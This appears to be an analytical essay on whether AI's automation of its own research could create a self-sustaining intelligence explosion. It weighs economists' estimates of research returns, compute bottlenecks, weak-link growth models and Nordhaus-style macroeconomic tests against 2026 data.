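The feedback loop can sustain itself if AI progress would keep speeding up even with computing power and human effort held constant. Economists judge this from how much progress research has produced in the past and how much AI now contributes to research. Most of their estimates suggest that the loop is still too weak. But the most important input is close to a guess, and plausible values for it put the loop's strength anywhere from a tenth of what is required to slightly more than enough.

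### How to estimate r

If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would speed up only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubled software efficiency (that is, if the returns to research, r, were above 1).

Estimating r means dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. Efficiency grows as the computing power needed for a fixed result falls. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the computing power needed to run a leading image-recognition system fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They measure effort by the number of researchers in the field. If that number had doubled every 20 months, r would be 20/15, or about 1.3. If it had doubled every 12 months, r would be 12/15, or 0.8.

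Eth and Davidson looked at several areas of machine learning and computer science and concluded that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort, which puts r above 1. They think AI able to do all AI research could therefore produce dramatically better systems on the same chips within months. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent, leaving aside any deliberate attempt to slow it down.

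Two more estimates date from September 2026. The Chan paper's central values give an r of about 1.39. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives almost exactly 1, because it treats software efficiency and research effort as both having tripled each year.

With an estimate this close to the border, small changes in the inputs decide which side r falls on. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of how fast efficiency grows, from 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at frontier scale to 10-fold a year for everything a company does to its software. If effort triples each year, those figures give an r of 0.8 and 2.1. The growth rate of effort is also uncertain. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and if effort only doubled each year, the 10-fold figure would give an r of 3.3.

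An estimate of r based on the number of researchers also leaves out computing power. Companies bought far more of it over the same years, and the extra experiments this allowed must account for some of the past gains. If researchers' stock of chips stopped growing, they would therefore achieve less than that estimate suggests.

### The strength of the present loop

Eth and Davidson can treat r as decisive because they assume that AI does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the research effort. People still do much of the work today, so a gain in efficiency adds less effort than that. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much less, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their calculation runs roughly like this:

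1. A company doubles its software efficiency without adding chips. Its best model then scores about 4.5 points higher on the index.
2. Each point adds about 9 percent to research effort, so 4.5 points add just under 50 percent.
3. Ideas have meanwhile become harder to find. With r at 1, making the next doubling as fast as the last takes twice the research effort. An extra 50 percent isn't enough, so progress slows down.

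The loop would sustain itself if each point made research about 15 percent more productive, the rate at which 4.5 points double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so on these figures Anthropic would have met that threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

The 9 percent comes from a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. By spring 2026, Anthropic's research staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9 percent per point.

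The strength of the loop can be measured as the number of doublings of research effort that follow from one doubling of software efficiency, multiplied by r. Like the reproduction number of an epidemic, this number must be above 1 for the loop to sustain itself. The calculation above gives 0.56, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to reach 1.

A loop below 1 can still speed up progress a lot as long as resources keep coming from outside. Suppose new chips and staff produce one doubling of efficiency. The feedback then adds 0.56 of a doubling, that gain adds another 0.32, and so on, to a total of about 2.3 doublings. A company whose resources grow steadily would eventually improve its software 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback. If it stopped adding resources, progress would begin to slow. METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities have been rising almost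 twice as fast is therefore compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself.

### Naam's gap of five to ten

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, estimates a much larger gap in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but calculates that the loop is still too weak by a factor of about five to ten to keep itself going. His chart of the loop's strength refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose figures imply a gap of less than a factor of two.

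Different estimates of how much AI adds to research can explain the entire difference. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes only people's output, and research needs other inputs too. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing an AI model. In their economic model, an input's share of spending measures how much it contributes. With a share of one third, making people four times as productive multiplies research effort by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. If AI only makes them twice as productive, it multiplies research effort by about 1.26.

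The strength of the loop is then

r × 6.5 × ln(gain in research effort) / 16

where ln is the natural logarithm, 16 is the number of index points over which the gain took place, and 6.5 is the number of points that a model gains when software efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.718. With r at 1, a gain of 1.6 gives a strength of 0.19, and a gain of 1.26 gives 0.09. The loop would have to be about 5 times as strong in the first case and 11 times in the second, which is almost exactly Naam's range.

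The table shows the strength for other values of r.

| Gain in research effort since February 2025 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 | r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 times | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 1.6 times | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 2 times | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.18 |

Only one cell is above 1, and it combines the most generous value of r with a gain that hardly anyone believes. The third row probably fits Anthropic best, since the company's central estimate in August was that AI had nearly doubled the speed of its research as a whole. With r at 1, the gap is then about 3.6. Naam's conclusion about the present therefore looks right, though his range may be somewhat high.

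His figure depends most on how much research effort each point of capability adds. Cunningham and colleagues admit they have almost no evidence about this. Two of them, in a note for METR (2026), also call the effect of better AI models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model. Even the 9 percent rests on mismatched data, because staff reported a fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Claude Opus 4.8.

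The average can also hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points raised research effort by a fifth and the last eight multiplied it by 3.3. The total gain would still be fourfold and the average still 9 percent per point, but each of the last eight points would have added about 15 percent, which is the threshold. Someone who accepts the fourfold figure could therefore still believe that the loop has just begun to sustain itself.

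### Replies to Naam

The best reply to Naam is that his number describes a period when people did much of the research, and that this period may soon end. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many of the field's leading figures, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks AI will then make so much progress in a single year that it equals the best experts in every field by 2030. If AI did all the research and efficiency gains turned fully into research effort, the strength of the loop would equal r. It could jump from 0.28 to 1 or more even if ideas stayed just as hard to find.

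Naam disputes that the jump would be so large. He thinks even fully autonomous self-improvement need not cause runaway growth, because progress keeps getting harder and maintaining the present pace already takes exponentially more resources. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), he doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would add dramatically to what AI can do. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues similarly in *Lossy self-improvement* that the more agents and computing power a company uses on a problem, the more of their work is repeated or lost. Lambert still expects large changes from AI, but thinks progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

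Patel notes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. He disagrees with Naam mainly about whether AI research needs those abilities as much as other jobs do.

Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but less than six weeks later METR's assessment of Anthropic reported some. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, urges some caution about that assessment, since Anthropic commissioned it and was about to go public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Even if METR is right, its finding doesn't refute Naam's calculation, because a feedback loop well below 1 can speed up progress while resources keep growing.

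Introducing Naam's article on his blog, Smith called it a cogent case that rests on many assumptions and said he was agnostic. Agnosticism seems about right for the next few years. In its note, METR reviews the reasons an acceleration might fade, finds none of the evidence overwhelming, and concludes that an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible. Naam, too, says he could be wrong and wants better data.

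### Four ways the loop could develop

People who argue about these numbers often picture automation differently. Toner and colleagues saw participants at their workshop repeatedly talk past one another for this reason, and they described four models of how AI could take over AI research.

In the explosion model, AI at first makes research perhaps 20 percent more productive. Faster research produces AI that can do more of the work, and the gain grows to 10-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but progress is so fast that AI can soon do them too, so the strength of the loop rises above 1 and remains above it.

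The fizzle model begins the same way, and AI may take over just as much of the work, but the strength of the feedback loop stays below 1 or falls back below it. Cunningham and colleagues show how it could fall. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process is 100 times as efficient, the total has fallen from 100 units to 50.5, and further improvement can save at most another half a unit. They call such an episode a growth spurt, and while it lasted it could look just like the start of an explosion.

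The third model is Amdahl's law, in which some kinds of work always stay with people. Suppose AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times as fast. A 100-day project then takes 28 days, 20 for the work people still do and 8 for the rest, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI makes that 80 percent a hundred times as fast, the project goes about 4.8 times as fast. However fast the AI becomes, people's share still takes 20 days, so the project can never go more than five times as fast.

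AI speeds up a project far more by taking over more of the work than by doing the same work faster. If AI did 90 percent of the project at only ten times human speed, the whole project would go 5.3 times as fast, which is faster than it could ever go with AI doing 80 percent. Halving the part that AI can't do doubles the maximum speedup. An explosion is therefore possible even under Amdahl's law, but only if that part keeps shrinking towards zero.

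In the expanding pie model, the part of the work that only people can do grows again. Suppose the AI's faster work creates a need for a new kind of checking that only people can do, which adds 10 days to each project. The project would then take 38 days, and the speed-up would drop from 3.6 to 2.6. People would accept the delay if the checking improved the results, so AI could still progress rapidly with researchers at the centre.

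All four models predict about the same outcome for 2026, with AI doing more of the work each month, research going somewhat faster, and people still directing it. The share of work that AI does therefore can't show which model applies. A company that wanted to find out could list the tasks that still delay its projects and check each year whether the list had become shorter or had only changed.

### Whether chips would hold back AI researchers

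Computing power, rather than human labor, may be what limits AI progress. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a company with a fixed number of chips could have a million brilliant AI researchers waiting for computing time.

Amdahl's law assumes that fast work can't make up for slow work. In research it sometimes can, since a team that is short of chips can think harder about which experiments are worth running. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma). A common formula, for research labour L and experimental computing power E that matter equally at the start, is

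research effort = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E. The table shows how research effort changes if a company adds researchers, human or artificial, but no chips.

| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.24 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
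| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

When σ is 0.5, research effort can never more than double, however many researchers there are, whereas computing power hardly limits it when σ is 2. But in the first row, where the ratio of labour to computing power has risen by half, the three cases give nearly the same result.

Past data can't settle the dispute, mainly because companies hired researchers and bought chips at roughly similar rates, so the ratio between the two never moved nearly as far as it would if AI took over the research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of the formula. Researchers could readily replace computing power in the first version but not in the second, which allows for experiments having to grow along with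 the frontier models.

Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. This is true of experiments on a model as good as last year's. But if researchers have to test an idea on a model as large as the newest one, and the newest one always takes all the computing power the company can spare, the number of such tests stays the same. How much the supply of chips would limit AI researchers therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

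There is some evidence that they predict it poorly. Cunningham and colleagues cite work which found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so part of the gain appears only when a company has enough computing power to use it. They illustrate the extreme case with a model in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

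where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is stuck at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100. Raising A further does nothing. An AI system could then keep making discoveries for years, and the company would have no computers big enough to benefit from them.

But companies may have found algorithms that suit ever larger computers because their computers kept growing. Nobody had much reason to look for methods that get the most out of a fixed number of chips. If the number of chips stopped growing, people and AI systems would start looking for such methods and might find large improvements, but data from the years of growth can't be used to estimate how large.

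Companies' spending also suggests that experiments are hard to replace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other runs. A company that could get the same results by thinking would presumably have bought fewer chips. But in 2024 only people could do that thinking, and people with the right skills were very expensive.

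The test by Jaffe and Sherburn suggests the opposite. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results as human experts with less than half the computing time, so better judgement did reduce the need for chips on those tasks. But it did not remove that need, and the tasks were small enough to fit on a single chip.

AI systems that do research also need chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A rise from 0.1 to 10 percent, for example, would leave about a tenth less computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the actual share at any company.

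### What a company could measure

AI agents make it possible to run an experiment that was never practical with people. A company can't hire ten times as many researchers for a month and then let them go, but it can start ten times as many agents on a Monday. It could assign research teams at random to one of three groups:

- The first works as usual.
- The second gets ten times as many agents, with the same computing power for experiments.
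- The third gets ten times as many agents and ten times the computing power for experiments.

After some months, the company would measure how far each group had reduced the computing power needed to reach a fixed result, then repeat the best methods on a full-sized model. It would need many teams so that a few lucky discoveries did not decide the outcome. The third group is needed to distinguish a shortage of chips from duplicated work. If it did far better than the second group, chips would be the bottleneck. If both did little better than the first, the agents were probably duplicating one another's work, and extra chips would not help much.

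Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar experiment with randomised amounts of labour and computing power. For companies that don't want to pay for it, they suggest a much cheaper substitute: asking managers to estimate how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. These estimates may be inaccurate, but they would give outsiders information they don't currently have.

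A second experiment would measure how much research effort each point of capability adds, the quantity Naam's calculation depends on most. Teams would do similar projects with the same people and chips, but with either an old or a new model. The two models should be far apart on the index. If they were one point apart, the company would have to distinguish a gain of 15 percent from one of 9 percent, and research is too unpredictable for that. If they were eight points apart, a loop at the threshold would make research effort about 3.4 times as large, while under the present estimate it would only double.

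The company would also have to publish how fast its software efficiency grows and how it divides its spending among staff, experiments and agents. Anyone could then calculate r and the strength of the loop for that company, but would have to repeat the calculation for each generation of models, because Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither GPT-1 nor GPT-2 was of much use to a researcher.

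## What economists would expect to see

Economists usually treat a singularity as a claim about output, prices and incomes, because faster progress inside AI companies makes little difference to most people until it reaches the rest of the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus set the threshold at 20 percent annual growth, which would double an economy in less than four years. At 2 percent, closer to the usual US rate, doubling takes 35 years.

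The American economy is nowhere near that threshold. A few indicators are moving as one would expect before a take-off, but they have been doing so for decades. Clark's remark to the IMF that AI is altering the world's economic trajectory could be true at much lower growth rates.

### What a take-off would do to prices and incomes

Cheap computing doesn't necessarily make an economy grow faster, because people need food as well as information, and factories also need labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus argues that the effect depends mainly on how easily information can replace these other goods and inputs (the elasticity of substitution). If the elasticity is above 1, businesses spend a growing share of their budgets on computers as computers get cheaper, and the economy's growth rate moves towards that of computing. If it is below 1, they spend a shrinking share, and better computers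 eventually stop adding to growth.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10 percent a year, and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. By then, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, but wages also rise sharply. For example, if output rises from 100 units to 1,000 while the workers' share falls from 53 percent to 20 percent, their income nearly quadruples, from 53 units to 200.

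Interest rates should also rise, possibly before growth does. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and added one for consumer spending. The table uses the American data in his 2015 working paper. He concluded in both that paper and the published version, Nordhaus (2021), that the singularity was not near.

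| What to measure | Sign of a coming singularity | What Nordhaus found | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consumer spending on goods that are getting cheaper fastest | Rises | Fell slightly, which took up to 0.1 points a year off growth | None |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Averaged 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | None |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100 percent | Rose by almost half a point a year after 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
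| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | Fell by 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s, but by only 0.5 percent from 2000 to 2012 | None |
| Capital relative to output | Rises very fast | Fell by 0.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2012 | None |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rises towards 100 percent | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8 percent in 1960 to 6.4 percent in 2012 | More than a century away |
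| Growth of real wages | Rises | Slowed from 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 percent from 2000 to 2013 | None |

Productivity here means multifactor productivity, the growth in output that added labour and capital don't explain. Five of the seven tests were negative. The other two showed movement towards a singularity, but so slow that Nordhaus put it about a century away.

The projected dates are the weakest part of the exercise, because Nordhaus assumed that capital's share of income would rise at a constant rate, while a singularity is by definition a process that speeds up. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when that share reaches about 80 percent. The share was about 40 percent, so at 0.47 percentage points a year it would take 85 years to get there. If the yearly rise itself grew by 5 percent a year, it would take 34 years.

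Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* raises the deeper objection that growth accelerates in this model although innovation never does. The tests are designed to detect an economy that gradually replaces people with machines that improve at a constant rate. Good's loop, in which the machines improve faster and faster, could begin without triggering any of these tests. But if the loop spread to the wider economy, it should eventually show up in most of these measures, and certainly in output.

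### How the tests read in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise with 12 indicators, three of them from Nordhaus. In July 2026 it reported "no decisive evidence of transformation". Six indicators were neutral, including output and productivity growth. Four gave mild evidence of transformation, including interest rates and electricity generation. The other two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, gave strong evidence.

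The "strong" rating is generous for the last two indicators. An indicator gets that rating if it is higher than 95 percent of the values expected had it stayed around its 2010 level. One that was already rising can meet this threshold just by continuing its old trend, and the lab notes that both have done so. They are also very similar to the two measures that Nordhaus found positive in 2015.

Economists disagree about whether at least one of the measures should rise or fall. Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise. The Stanford lab left this measure out because it expects each machine eventually to produce more and more, which would make the ratio fall.

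**Productivity.** American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). One quarter means little, and the bureau's first estimate was 3.6 percent. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.4 percent. It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

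There is some dispute about AI's part in the recovery. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that businesses have spent years reorganizing around AI and are now starting to see the gains. The economist Gregory Daco, whom Roytburg (2026) cites in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, thinks the gains so far predate AI.

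Output per hour also rises when firms shed surplus staff after a downturn, even without new technology. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that through 2025, output grew about as fast as it had between 2013 and 2019, while the growth of labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. Labour-saving technology could explain this, but it fits poorly with the growth of capital, which also slowed.

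**Income shares.** Workers received 52.7 percent of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby 2026) gives a share of 63.9 percent for early 2000. The share has since fallen by about 0.42 percentage points a year, slightly slower than the trend that Nordhaus extended. At that pace, capital's share would reach 80 percent shortly after 2100, a date that has hardly changed after eleven years of remarkable progress in AI.

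The decline in workers' share of income is also much older than today's AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share peaked at 66.2 percent in 1960. It fell by a full point between the first and third quarters of 2026, but two quarters are far too few to establish a trend. If that pace continued, capital's share would reach 80 percent in about 16 years.

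Profits have grown quickly. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by 9 percent in the second quarter, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that nonfinancial companies' profit per unit of output was 18.7 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. These figures combine companies that profit from AI with others, such as oil producers that profit from expensive fuel. Wages have not yet soared as they do in Nordhaus's simulation, and real hourly pay rose by only 0.7 percent over the same year.

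The clearest change is in computing investment. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that spending on information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter, and spending on software at 9.6 percent. Yet the Stanford lab finds that information processing equipment has only regained the share of business equipment it had in the early 2000s, around the time of the dot-com boom.

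Americans worked 0.2 percent more hours than a year earlier and produced 2.6 percent more output. If AI were replacing workers across the economy faster than they could find other work, hours would be falling. Growth in other work could still be offsetting a loss of office jobs.

AI may also spread to new firms slowly. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, reports that only a net 4 percent of firms expect to start using AI over the next three years. About a quarter of the individuals who use AI do so daily. Much of AI's effect on productivity will therefore depend on what existing users do with it.

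### When growth would explode

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out in 2019 what it would take for automation to make growth explode. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) summarizes their result that bottlenecks may hold growth back, but an explosion is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

A simplified model shows why both matter. Let α be the share of production that machines do, and s the share of research that they do. Let r be the returns to research again, but for technology in the whole economy instead of AI software. A 1 percent improvement in technology sets off the following chain:

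1. Output rises by 1 percent. Some of the extra output pays for more machines, which raise output again, and so on. Once this has run its course, output and the stock of machines are both up by 1/(1 − α) percent.
2. The research sector gets its part of the new machines, so research effort rises by s/(1 − α) percent.
3. The extra research improves technology by a further s × r/(1 − α) percent.

If the last figure is above 1, each improvement leads to a bigger one, and growth explodes. Suppose machines do all the research and r is 0.3, so ideas quickly get harder to find. With α at 0.47, about capital's present share of income, the figure is 0.57, and growth doesn't explode. With α at 0.8, it is 1.5. The figure rises without limit as α approaches 1, so any positive r is enough for explosive growth once machines do everything.

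In this model, 80 percent automation would be more than enough. But the model keeps α fixed, which assumes that machines and people can replace each other fairly easily. If they can't, the tasks people still do become more important as everything else gets cheaper.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti build their model around such tasks, which they call weak links. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, so total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

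In a hypothetical clinic, every patient needs an hour of scan reading and an hour of physical examination, and neither can replace the other. The staff work a total of 100 hours a day, so they treat 50 patients. Each year, AI then halves the time needed to read a scan, and the staff spend the time they save on examinations.

| Year | Hours per scan | Patients per day | Growth | Scans' share of working time |
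|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 80 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 89 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 94 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 97 | 3% | 3% |

The AI improves as quickly in the fifth year as in the first, but the clinic has almost stopped growing. The clinic can never treat more than 100 patients a day unless somebody speeds up the examinations. This is Amdahl's law applied to an economy instead of AI research. The last column shows why capital's share of income may stay low in an economy full of excellent machines, because the machines' work becomes so cheap that it accounts for little of total spending.

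*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes an example from Charles Jones. The computer on an office desk is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

If machines took over the examinations too, the clinic could start growing again. Jones and Tonetti find that most past growth came from machines taking over tasks that people used to do. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even if the machines had improved as much as they did.

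Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, income becomes infinite around 2060. Even then, this happens only when machines take over the last weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise concludes that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

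The simulations are less reliable than the principle. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they had to use ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a measurement they describe as "heroic". The gap between their two scenarios also shows how much the results depend on the assumed speed of automation.

Critics of Jones and Tonetti disagree with them on this point. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in their fastest scenario. The forecasts differ mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

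Businesses can sometimes avoid a weak link instead of automating it. The clinic might find a blood test that makes most examinations unnecessary. Past data on how well one task can replace another reflect the alternatives people had thought of, and AI that is good at research might find many more. But somebody would still have to test the new method on patients, and a regulator would have to approve it.

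### Small estimates and large ones

Before AI agents became common, some economists expected AI to add very little to productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu of MIT that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI could profitably do within ten years by the average cost saving. To use round numbers close to his, if AI affects 5 percent of the work and makes it 15 percent cheaper, the economy gains 0.75 percent over ten years.

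Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method that year but questioned some of these inputs. They estimated 0.7 points a year, which would make the economy about 7 percent more productive after a decade. The sevenfold difference came from judgements about what AI could do and how much it would save.

Acemoglu's inputs are out of date. They came from studies of early chat assistants, whereas OpenAI's agents now complete some research tasks that would take a skilled person days. His method also can't produce an explosion, whatever the inputs, because it leaves out AI's effect on research. But his estimate is still consistent with the official statistics. Productivity has grown about 0.1 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than it has on average since 1947, and that difference could have many causes.

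Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the opposing case in 2023, arguing that explosive growth is possible. At present, an economy can double its machines by saving, but not its workers. If AI systems and robots could do all the work, the economy could double both. Output and research would then double, and the additional research would improve technology.

Suppose each doubling of machines and AI workers improves technology by 10 percent. Each doubling then multiplies output by 2.2, and if the economy keeps investing the same share of output, each doubling takes 9 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes seven years, infinitely many doublings fit into 77 years. If each doubling improves technology by 30 percent instead, they fit into about 30 years. Nobody should take the infinity literally, here or in the models of AI research.

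Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* reaches a cautious version of this conclusion, that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". It considers several objections, including that growth of 30 percent a year is unprecedented, that research yields diminishing returns, and that a few tasks might be hard to automate and slow down the rest.

The lack of a precedent is the least convincing of these objections, since growth of 2 percent a year had no precedent before the Industrial Revolution either. The calculation already includes diminishing returns, which slow the explosion but don't necessarily prevent it. Tasks that resist automation are a much more serious problem, because the argument for explosive growth assumes there are none. Economists who accept weak links and economists who expect an explosion could use the same equations and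 disagree only about whether and when machines will do every task.

### A quiet economy and a building boom

An intelligence explosion inside AI companies could begin without any visible effect on national output. Suppose one of these companies sells $100 billion of services a year, about 0.3 percent of the American economy's output. If its models became ten times as useful but its sales only doubled, that would add at most 0.3 points to growth for one year. Nobody would notice this in the quarterly figures, because growth varies much more than that from quarter to quarter. It fell to an annual rate of 0.2 percent at the end of 2025 and stood at 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, as Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

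The statistics also arrive late. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) appeared on 25 November, almost five months after the quarter began, and raised the October estimate by 0.9 points. If one turn of the software loop takes three months, an AI company could finish a turn before anyone had reliable figures for the quarter in which it began.

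It is less plausible that statisticians are missing a boom. Nordhaus estimated that consumers' purchases of information technology made up about 2.5 percent of output. Even if official figures understated productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, which he considered an upper bound, they would understate overall growth by only a quarter of a point. (The working paper says 0.025 points, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) An error of a quarter of a point matters if the question is whether productivity is growing at 2.2 or 2.4 percent, but it is too small to hide growth of 20 percent.

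So steady economic growth at the usual rate is good evidence that the wider economy has not taken off, but it tells us little about the feedback loop in AI research inside the laboratories. It becomes better evidence the longer it lasts. If companies announced superhuman AI researchers and output was still growing by 2 percent a year a decade later, either the researchers would be less capable than claimed or the weak links would be severely limiting growth.

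The investment boom is just as easy to misread, because constructing a building counts towards output whether or not anyone uses it. If a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, including $6 billion of imported chips, the project adds $4 billion to domestic output even if the chips sit idle. Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that imports offset part of the boom's effect on growth.

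Investment shows what companies expect. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and are forecast to spend roughly double that in 2026. They add that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. From the projected spending, they infer that the firms are preparing for AI to make their sector about 2.7 times as productive. That would be an enormous gain, but a single gain is far from growth that keeps accelerating.

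The firms may also be wrong. According to Econofact, American railway companies in the nineteenth century borrowed heavily to build far more track than anyone needed at the time. Many went bankrupt and caused a big New York bank to fail, and the panic of 1873 followed. Each company may have had good reasons to build before its rivals, and today's technology firms are in a similar position.

Even well-judged investment would not show that a self-sustaining loop exists, since the extra chips alone could explain any faster progress.

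## What forecasters expect and how far to trust them

A company that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on chips is making an implicit forecast. Many people in AI state their forecasts openly, usually with a date between 2027 and 2030, but these dates refer to different events.

### What each forecast is about

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people mean by AI "timelines". They include the arrival of an AI system with a particular ability, the point when AI has taken over AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart.

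Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gave a probability of at least 60 percent that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Because this forecast is about what a system could do, it could come true while people still run the research at every company. People could also easily disagree about whether it has come true, because "plausibly" is vague. Clark expected that within a year or two a smaller model, well behind the frontier, would train its successor from start to finish.

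In May, Clark still counted it as weak evidence against this forecast that no AI system had produced an insight to match Move 37, a startling move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against a Go champion ten years earlier. That evidence is much weaker now that AI has supplied the main ideas for the minimum spanning tree result in November. By then, Clark had already moved the likely date forward to 2027.

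Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has two targets, which Lermen (2026) summarizes in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* as an autonomous research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system, made up of many agents, by 2028. Toner and colleagues give OpenAI's date for a "true automated AI researcher" as March 2028. These goals come without probabilities, and a company may set an ambitious goal without expecting to meet it.

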